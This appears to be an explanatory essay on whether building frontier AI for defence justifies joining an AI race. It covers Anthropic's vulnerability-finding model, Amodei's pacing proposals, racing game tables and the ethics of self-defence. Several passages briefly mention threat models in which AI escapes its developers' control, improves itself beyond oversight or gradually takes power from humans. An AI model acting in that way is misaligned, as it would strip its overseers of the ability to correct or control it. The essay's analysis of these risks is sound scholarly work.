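# Building powerful AI for defence: the ethics of joining a race, and what individuals and groups are responsible for

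## What it means to join an AI race for the sake of defence

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also describe those systems as dangerous. One of the reasons they give for building them anyway is that other developers will do so regardless, and people will need capable AI to defend themselves. This *argument from defence* raises the questions of whether it is sound and what any one engineer, company or government is responsible for, since each controls only a small part of what happens.

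Suppose a company expects to be able to train a model that can find security flaws in almost any software. The company thinks the model is dangerous because anyone who finds a flaw can use it to break in, but it expects its rivals to have a similar model within months. It can choose not to build the model, or it can build it before its rivals do and give it to the people who maintain the software, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers find them.

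Anthropic, an American AI developer, was in roughly this position in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who would take less care. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

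The comparison with the imagined company is only rough, because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding flaws came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. The model already existed at the time of the April announcement, and the decision to train it was a separate one. A company could be right to give defenders a finished model even if it was wrong to build it.

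This account comes from an interested party, though outsiders have checked parts of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, combined about fifteen tests of cyber skill and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Those tests mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, so the figure is a better guide to the model's danger than to its value for repairing flaws. The real gap may have been shorter, because 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that his company was seeing similar results with its own model. The security experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* agreed that the capabilities matter, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

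### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Mythos Preview was one in April 2026. A model can lose this label without changing, because the label depends on how capable other models are.

*Defensive capability* is the ability to prevent, detect or withstand harm done with or by other AI systems. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. An attacker could have used this discovery, but it served defence because the maintainers heard of it first and had time to repair the flaw, which they did. Whether a capability is defensive therefore depends more on who has it, and when, than on the kind of model.

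An *AI race* is a situation in which several developers or states speed up AI work because they fear that others will get ahead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that there is no race, because competition in AI has no end point and knowledge leaks quickly from leaders to followers, so a lead brings only a passing advantage. They do not deny that officials act out of fear of falling behind, and they cite Vice President Vance, who worried that an American pause could end in subjection to Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who said of military AI that "speed wins". Speeding up AI work out of such fear is enough for a race in the sense used here, even if nobody can win it.

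Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race helps to create one through a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response. Suppose American agencies use a flaw-finding model to repair their own networks. Chinese officials can see that the United States has the model but not whether it will only ever be used for repairs, so they fund one of their own. American officials now face the same uncertainty about China, even if both governments wanted only protection.

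In a *collective action problem*, each party does what seems best for it alone, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two companies might both prefer that each spend two more months testing its next model. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other, so both release early, with less testing than either wanted. This can happen even when each company knows exactly what the other intends, whereas a security dilemma is driven by doubt about intentions.

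There are two ways out of the race. In a *unilateral exit*, one worker, company or state stops while the others go on. An Anthropic researcher did this in September 2026, resigning with a warning about the technology (*The problem with slowing down AI*, The Times of Israel). In a *joint exit*, all or nearly all the parties stop or slow down together. Nobody has yet brought one about, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with rival laboratories.

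Many real proposals call for less than a full stop. *Pacing*, for example, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's latest step is an example of pacing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing in the meantime.

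### Who is racing in late 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest AI laboratories, all American-owned. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic estimates the big Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind it. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has a stake in that estimate. Governments take part as well. The stated goal of the American AI Action Plan of 2025 is dominance in a global race. Yet in September 2026 senior figures at all four American laboratories endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI renewed the call on 30 November.

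### Four levels of the same question

Whether to go on building can come up for four different deciders, and each has different things in its power.

1. A worker decides whether to take or keep a job at an AI company, and which projects to work on there.
2. A company decides what to train, when to train it and who may use the result.
3. A state decides whether to fund its developers, restrain them or leave them alone, and what to offer other states.
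4. All the parties together face the question whether anyone should build such systems now, and how fast.

A joint exit by companies can also be a unilateral exit by their country. This would happen if every American company joined the pause that Altman discussed while the Chinese developers carried on.

What all developers should do together may differ from what one company should do, or what one of its employees should do. Even if it would be best for every developer to stop, it does not follow that Anthropic ought to stop while OpenAI and DeepSeek continue, because stopping alone would have different results. This does not show that Anthropic may continue, since there could be reasons against building powerful AI whatever others do. Likewise, companies might do a great deal of good by all stopping together, even if each would do harm or no good by stopping alone. An engineer may think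 that her employer should never have trained a model and still stay, because leaving would not undo the training and she can improve the tests.

The steps available for slowing an AI race differ for a single company, a group of companies and governments, as the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward in September shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access like that of an employee. He wrote that common limits on the rate of progress need coordination among companies and in some cases help from governments, because parts of such coordination are legally difficult. Agreement with authoritarian states is a matter for governments. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without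 waiting for the government, and said that a failure to do so would expose the call as a bid to capture the regulators. Sacks thus judged whether the companies were sincere about what all should do by whether each would do it alone. Whether that test is fair depends on what a company can achieve by itself and what it would lose by trying.

Reasons, like answers, can apply at one level but not another. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He also thinks a stop is infeasible. The first reason assumes that authoritarian states would continue while others stopped, so it would not apply to a joint exit that included them and that everyone could verify. The second would still apply, as would the third if AI can be built safely.

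How long a slowdown can last also depends on who takes part. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over their Chinese rivals, who would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic estimates that lead at six to twelve months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a slowdown of that length would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. He would have the United States first pause research and development, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

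### Three senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for the dangers of AI can mean asking who caused them, who is open to blame for them, or who has a duty to do something about them. These are often different people.

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it, and can have a duty to deal with a harm that somebody else caused. The old flaw in OpenBSD illustrates both. Whoever wrote the faulty code 27 years ago caused the flaw, but if that programmer worked with ordinary care, they deserve little blame, since decades of expert review missed it too. The duty to repair it fell on the present maintainers, some of whom may have had no part in writing the code.

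Someone can also be to blame without causing harm. If a company skips a safety test to save a week and the model it releases turns out to be harmless, the company is still open to blame for risking other people's safety. What someone knew, what they intended and what else they could have done all affect their blame, but not whether they caused a harm.

The three senses of responsibility are easy to confuse in a race. An engineer who says "it would have happened without me" is making a causal claim about how much difference her own work made. That doesn't settle whether she can be blamed for joining in, or whether she has a duty to warn, to refuse or to help repair any harm. When Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, he makes a causal claim from which duties may follow, but he doesn't blame anyone.

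### Organised groups and mere sets of people

A company can have duties in much the way that a person can. Through its officers, board and rules about whose decision counts, it can weigh reasons, make a decision and keep to it even as its staff change. Anthropic could decide to delay a model and move more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei could also write on its behalf that it would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. That commitment makes sense only if the company can form a view and act on it. Some philosophers hold that, strictly speaking, only human beings have duties, and they would treat the company's duty as shorthand for the duties its directors and staff have in their roles. On either view, the whole duty does not fall on every member, so a company's duty to test a model does not require its receptionist to test it.

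A state is an agent in the same sense, however much its officials disagree. A company's workforce usually is not, because its members have no way to make decisions together until they form a union or some other body that can speak for them.

"The AI industry" is likewise a set of companies and people, with no board, no vote and no one who can bind the rest. On 12 September, the senior figures at the four American laboratories backed a slower pace in separate statements over nine hours. None of them could commit another of the four, let alone DeepSeek. So the claim that the industry has a duty to slow down must be shorthand. It may mean that each company should slow down whatever the others do, that each should help create a body that could decide for all of them, or that governments should impose a rule. These are different duties, and a company could meet one and fail another.

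People also disagree about whether the companies should organise themselves this way. According to UA.News, Amodei holds that only a law can secure wide compliance. The Times of Israel reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned laboratories in one country write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Project Glasswing is more modest. Its members share what they learn, but Anthropic decides who may use the model.

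The parties to the race have no procedure for making decisions as a group. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other, but it would give them no way to decide together to stop.

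## The argument that defence justifies building powerful AI

Nobody can decide for all the developers together, so each has to choose whether to build while guessing what the others will do. The argument from defence is one answer to that problem. The full argument has five premises, in which "we" means the company or state that is deciding.

1. Others will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
2. Defending people against it takes frontier models.
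3. The outcome is better if we have such models than if we do not.
4. Our taking part does not add more danger than it removes.
5. We may impose the danger that remains on bystanders, who never agreed to it.

As it stands, the argument fails if any of these premises is false. The first three concern what good building powerful AI would do, and the last two concern what harm it would do and who would suffer it. The benefits come first because without any, there would be nothing to weigh against the harm.

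### Three versions of the argument

People use the argument to support at least three strategies: building powerful AI before a worse actor does, arming defenders, and setting an example that rivals will follow.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential case that the United States and its allies should be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expects it to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. Between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died, compared with 292 people on the coalition side. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that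 a dictator who had superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Ideally, he wants the United States and its allies to have a two-year lead, so that they can spend part of it on safety.

Amodei expresses a similar fear in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He writes that other countries could hardly defend themselves if one state's military controlled it and nobody else had an equivalent. He wants democracies to have such systems first, but would forbid those democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

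The case for arming defenders is less about who finishes first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version *defensive acceleration*. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and tests that detect new viruses in wastewater. In November, Amodei made the related claim that AI systems could be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

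The two men disagree about how far to trust the people in charge. Buterin wants protection that works even if the good guys are not in control. Project Glasswing works only if Anthropic chooses its partners well and keeps the model away from everyone else. Most of what Buterin wants to build doesn't need a frontier model, so someone could support his whole programme and still think that Anthropic should not have trained Mythos Preview.

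Amodei's own theory is that Anthropic exists to set an example, which he calls the *race to the top*. In November, he said that Anthropic publishes safety techniques other companies can adopt, and that its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He also said that its responsible practices attract skilled staff, so rivals match them to compete for the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. This is a founder's account of his own company, and it does not establish how many of those practices rivals would have adopted anyway.

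Amodei insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that there is a tension, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

Getting to powerful AI first and setting an example for other developers are different strategies, but it is easy to slide from one to the other. In September Amodei warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and then presented the race to the top as a middle way between not building and building too fast. But the warning is a reason for getting there first. A company can show others in California how to build carefully without doing anything to keep AI from an authoritarian state. It might even have to choose between the two aims, because it needs secrecy to win but has to be open, at least about safety methods, to set an example.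 Setting an example also doesn't depend on the premise that defence requires frontier models. If rivals copy good tests and safeguards, the world gains even if those models turn out to be useless for defence.

### What the ethics of self-defence requires

People who call their work defence are appealing to a part of ethics with fairly strict rules. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions on which philosophers generally agree. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's, and the force must be both proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. Writers on the ethics of war usually add a reasonable chance of success. Many also hold that the threat must be imminent. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, lists imminence, necessity and proportionality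 as the three most significant limits on self-defence.

*Self-defense* (Parry and Frowe, 2021) begins with a case in which a jealous man is trying to kill someone who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Only strict pacifists deny that the victim may throw it. Training a frontier model does not injure any attacker, so it is more like getting the grenade beforehand and keeping it in a block of flats. The usual tests for justified defence still apply, since the grenade's owner gives defence as his reason for endangering other people, but they apply to a risk rather than a deliberate killing.

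### Is there a real threat?

The premise that others will build dangerous AI anyway has good support when applied to a single company. Amodei wrote in January that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and the small gaps between the leading American laboratories support his claim. But "nearly as fast" still implies some delay. Amodei himself argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, so a delay of a few months may also help.

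The premise is much less secure for a state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that no state is certain to race regardless of what its rivals do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) A state that races makes its rivals fear domination, and it may convince them that mutual restraint is hopeless. The paper also argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved freely between countries. The calls for a slower pace in September 2026 suggest that this judgement is out of date in at least one respect, but the paper's point that a state can influence whether its rivals race doesn't depend on it.

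Amodei's view on this has changed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was proposing a joint slowdown that would include China if possible. If there is any real prospect of such an agreement, the claim that others will build powerful AI "whatever we do" is too strong, because what they build depends partly on what can be agreed.

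The argument also depends on whether the threat is unjustified. A Chinese developer can make the same argument about American models, and the two sides cannot both be only defending themselves against the other's aggression. Aschenbrenner would reply that the sides differ, because free societies can correct their errors, while a dictator with superintelligence could prevent anyone from correcting his. That gives some reason to prefer one side's interests, but it does not help an American company whose nearest competitors are also American, unless the company can show that they are more careless than it is.

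### Self-defence or preventive war?

How imminent the threat is depends on the version of the argument. Amodei reported in January that attackers had already used AI to lead cyberattacks, including large-scale attacks for state espionage. Equipping software maintainers to defend against such attacks addresses a present danger. World domination by a state with superintelligence is a less immediate threat, because the state would first have to build the system, keep control of it and decide to use it for conquest. In this respect, building superintelligence before such a state does resembles preventive war, which *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) defines as war against threats that are not imminent.

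That article argues for dropping the requirement of imminence. If using force now is the only way to stop an attack, it makes little sense to demand that the victim wait until it is too late. Advocates of racing can likewise argue that once a hostile state has superintelligence, it may be too late to act.

But distant threats are hard to judge. As Alexander (2011) observes in *Self-Defense*, all self-defence is pre-emptive, since the defender acts before the blow falls, yet philosophers have written very little about how sure the defender must be. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly a threat can be misjudged. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported it, and according to Ferzan, in *Defending Imminence*, the average American believed it was a justifiable act of self-defence. But inspectors never found the stockpiles of weapons that had been the main reason for the war.

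Building a powerful model is importantly different from invading another country, but it may still alarm rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, and he expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". A rival government that agreed with him would have reason to treat building the model as the start of an attack.

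### Is a frontier model necessary?

An act of defence is necessary only if no less harmful means would work. Amodei argues directly in his January essay that frontier models pass this test. He writes that defenders can answer drones with drones and cyberattacks with better cyberdefence, but only if their AI is about as powerful as the attacker's. Elsewhere in the essay he is less confident. AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the defenders' models might fail for the same reasons as the ones they are fighting. In some fields, attackers would also have an advantage even if both sides had equally powerful AI.

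Amodei worries most about biology. A virus spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to detect it and then get vaccines or treatment to huge numbers of people. He therefore expects most of the protection to come from safeguards that stop AI models from helping attackers. These safeguards are valuable, but they guard against a danger that the models create, so they can't be a reason for building the models. He also supports legally requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening doesn't require a frontier model, though he wants it in addition to AI safeguards, not instead of them.

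The premise is strongest in computer security. Mythos Preview found an old OpenBSD flaw that human reviewers had missed. Once the maintainers had written a repair, any machine that installed it was safe from attacks through that flaw, however capable the attacker's model. So a frontier model may be necessary for finding some flaws, but patching them depends on maintainers having time to write repairs and owners installing them. Buterin suggests encouraging owners by making them legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. It is still unclear how much protection older models and faster patching could give without a frontier model.

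The objection to his own programme that Buterin found most compelling was that it might take too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people cannot fill the world with air filters and secure software fast enough. He accepts that in this case someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One design would let industrial AI chips run only if three international bodies approved it each week. This form of defence would need agreement among states, but no new frontier model.

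Export controls on chips are a milder form of the same idea. Amodei says they may be the most important single measure, because China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity. Aschenbrenner was more doubtful in 2024, because he thought China could make do with less advanced chips, build more power stations than the United States and steal the algorithms. Controls also do nothing about a careless developer at home. Amodei wants them to hold China back so that democracies can build with more care, not as a substitute for building.

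Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing neglect another alternative, international agreement. States could set common rules for safe development, or agree not to build AGI yet, and back the agreement with inspections and penalties. The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on some matters during the Cold War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider threats to sabotage or attack a rival's data centres, but find it unclear whether such threats would be safer than racing, since they could lead to nuclear war.

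Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a side that cheats could gain everything. This is a serious difficulty, but it depends on the assumption that a small lead brings dominance, which also makes racing attractive. If that assumption is false, there is less to gain from either cheating on a treaty or winning the race.

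Someone who argues that building powerful AI is necessary should also have pushed hard for the alternatives. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, asked why Amodei's policy proposals in January were so timid if he believed that extreme danger was near. Amodei then wanted to begin with transparency laws. The outline for legislation Amodei published in November goes much further and includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. This answers part of the complaint, although Anthropic kept building in the ten months between.

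### What does the winner do next?

A defence that has no prospect of working cannot justify the danger it creates. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks those who want to race what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and begin a crash programme of its own. The United States could try to hack that programme, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic plans, and thinks the easy ones would leave everybody in a new arms race. He sees the same mistake in the American atomic bomb project, whose leaders carried on after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project, without asking what they would do when other countries wanted the bomb.

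Aschenbrenner's answer, in 2024, was that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. China would have to believe both that it had lost and that the winner would keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the second difficulty, exploring how a leading state might convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could. More confidence on this point might be enough to dissuade them from preventive war. The paper claims only that the idea deserves to be weighed against others.

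Amodei's answer is that the rival might never catch up. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so Amodei thinks that the leader's advantage could run away from everyone else. Nick Bostrom's term for the end of this process is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that anyone would get one:

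- A system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and still have no such power over one at level 29.
- A state that is falling behind can steal the leader's model. On a five-point scale of security against theft, the authors put AI companies at about two or three.
- It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- If AI improved itself fast enough to open up a huge lead, the leader might lose control of it, and then no state would have the advantage.

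The size of the actual lead makes the problem worse. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years, and thought two months would leave no margin for safety. Anthropic's estimate of the American lead falls between these figures. Amodei would use that lead to go more slowly, which may be wise, but a country that uses up its lead on safety can't also use it against its rivals.

The question is easier to answer for those who want to arm defenders. A repaired flaw stays repaired after China or a criminal gang obtains a similar model, so a head start of a few months can have a lasting benefit. The next model may find flaws that the last one missed, and defenders will then need another head start. They never win a final victory, but the case for arming them doesn't depend on one. Whether Project Glasswing gave defenders more time is an empirical question.

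### Is the danger proportionate?

The outcome is better only if the gain is also worth the risk. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that a state can finish an arms race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than when it started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point by treating the race as a game between two states. The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes for the state that is deciding, and higher is better.

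| Outcome | The case for racing | With the risks counted in full | With doubts about dominance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the usual case for racing, a state that races gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. The authors lower the value of a two-sided race because they think its advocates underrate the risks. These include AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, because new models replace old ones before researchers have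 learned what they can from them.

Advocates of racing partly answer this by arguing that researchers need capable models to learn how to make capable models safe. Amodei compares trying to do this with 2023's systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That was a good reason to build today's models, but not to rush the next ones, as his own call for a slower pace implies.

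In the last column, racing no longer gains a state anything against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and it still benefits if its rival races, so on these numbers a state with any doubt about its rival should race. The case against racing therefore depends on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, though they mention that human extinction could be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a two-sided race were likely enough to end in extinction, it would be the worst outcome in the table, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

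Amodei's condition for stopping, a belief that AI cannot be built safely, is a test of proportionality too, but it is hard to meet. It may be possible to build AI safely, but not at the speed of the present race. The condition also leaves the judgement to Anthropic, which makes money from building AI, and when he stated it, Amodei did not say what evidence would settle the matter. The condition would not require the company to stop even if it learned that its models gave defenders no advantage.

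*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties under international law, accepts national defence as a legitimate aim but argues that it could never justify developing AI if the result were that humanity lost control and died out. Hardly anyone would disagree. But the people who decide whether to build face only some probability of that result, and they disagree widely about how large it is. There is also no accepted rule for how much of such a risk defence can justify. Their decision is harder to judge than that of the person with the grenade in his flat, who knows roughly what it would do if it went off, and whose neighbours could ask him to get rid of it.

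## How taking part in the race can itself do harm

A company that builds a frontier model may well prompt its rivals to build more powerful ones. Someone who keeps a grenade in his flat also endangers others, but he does not usually prompt his neighbours to buy grenades. The fourth premise of the argument from defence, that taking part adds no more danger than it removes, therefore has to cover what the company leads others to do as well as what its own models do. The fifth premise is that the company is morally permitted to impose the remaining danger on people who never agreed to it.

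### Speeding up the field

A strong new developer can speed up its rivals. Its best model shows them what is possible, and they may lose customers until they match it. Its success attracts investors to the whole industry, and its methods leak. Models also now help build their successors. Amodei gave this as his main reason for saying in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He conceded in November that being ahead adds to this speed, but said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

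In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to run both races. He thinks this isn't worth it because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals could copy all of Anthropic's safety practices and still not be safe. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

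The best reply to the objection that Anthropic sped up the race by joining it is that its rivals were racing anyway. A company that is already spending all the money it can raise cannot go much faster because of one more competitor, but it can easily copy a good safety test. A new entrant might therefore improve safety a lot while adding little speed. This reply is stronger when many companies are already racing than when few are. It became weaker in September, when senior figures at Anthropic's American rivals backed a slower pace. If they meant it, each company is going faster than it would like because of the others, so the speed of any one of them matters more than the reply implies.

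### When the good and the harm cancel out

An example with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe if a company stays out of the race. If the company joins, other companies copy its safety practices, which lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, but they also speed up, which raises it by 1.5 points. The risk is now 10 − 1 + 1.5 = 10.5 per cent, so the company has made the world slightly more dangerous even though its safety work succeeded.

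The company breaks even when its influence on safety lowers the risk by as much as its acceleration of AI raises it. It would have to increase the first effect to 1.5 points or reduce the second to 1 point. Suppose the acceleration adds 1.5 points because powerful AI arrives six months sooner, with each month adding 0.25 points. The company would break even if it sped things up by four months instead. The starting risk doesn't affect this calculation, so people who disagree about whether the danger is 5 or 40 per cent could still agree about whether the company should join.

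The table adds two other possibilities. In one, the company stays in second place, which halves its acceleration but reduces its influence by only a quarter. In the other, it leads and gives defenders a head start worth half a point.

| What the company does | Influence on safety | Help to defenders | Acceleration | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Joins and leads | −1 | 0 | +1.5 | 10.5% |
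| Joins and stays second | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | 10% |
| Leads and helps defenders | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 10% |

With these numbers, second place is better than first. That would change if a company in second place lost most of its influence and hardly slowed anyone down, so the comparison depends heavily on Amodei's footnote.

Nobody knows the real numbers. A rival that adopts a safeguard might have done so anyway, and one that releases a model early may have had other reasons. One announcement can also encourage both safeguards and early releases. When Anthropic explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview, it gave an example of restraint but also told its competitors how much such a model could do. The companies' past behaviour offers some evidence of how they affect each other's pace, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much risk a month's acceleration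 adds.

The harm done by speeding up AI development also depends on when it happens. If Amodei is right that extra time would have been of little use in 2023 but is valuable now, acceleration does more harm today than it did in Anthropic's early years. In that case, a company that was right to join the race could be wrong to continue at the same speed.

Suppose someone can say only that the company's influence would lower the risk by 0.5 to 2 points and that the acceleration it causes would raise it by 0.5 to 3. Joining could then lower the risk by as much as 1.5 points or raise it by as much as 2.5. A well-meaning company in that position could study the question carefully and still not know whether it was doing good or harm.

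### Can belief in a race create one?

People who believe the first premise, that others will build dangerous AI anyway, may act in ways that make it true. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of racing. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely.

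Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how talk of AI dominance could lead to a race. American companies seeking government support tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, and Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that falling behind means being dominated permanently, they have reason to catch up at any cost or to stop American development by force. Werner fears they might seize Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

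Some claims about China seem to have been premature. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The American AI Action Plan came out just before a 2025 conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

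Believing in a race with China can do harm even if China never responds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use fear of China to argue against regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Such rules could have slowed every company at once. Without them, each company must decide alone whether to be careful and risk falling behind its competitors.

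An advocate of racing can fairly reply that a warning does not create a danger that already exists. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Werner herself accepts that alarm would be reasonable if the Chinese government were fully committed and the United States were behind, though in August 2024 she thought China trailed by about a year. Part of the race also has little to do with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the story of a race between the two countries largely a fiction and describes the real race to AGI as mostly among American companies.

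The evidence so far does not support the strongest form of the self-fulfilment claim either, which is that talk of a race reliably draws a rival into a race to AGI. American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, so such talk should have had time to produce this effect. Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is some comfort to those who talk of a race, since their talk has not yet had the effect that critics feared. But it also undermines what they say, because it suggests that the Chinese government, the rival they most want to beat, is not yet racing.

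### A justification that every racer can use

If fear of a less careful rival justifies Anthropic in building powerful AI, a similar fear justifies OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese government in doing the same. This reasoning gives none of them a reason to stop, and each time one of them acts on it, the others have more to fear.

Werner describes a feedback loop of this kind. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each government could describe its actions as protection. These moves show how quickly each side can use the other's latest action to justify its own, but they concerned chips and do not prove that training a frontier model provokes the same response.

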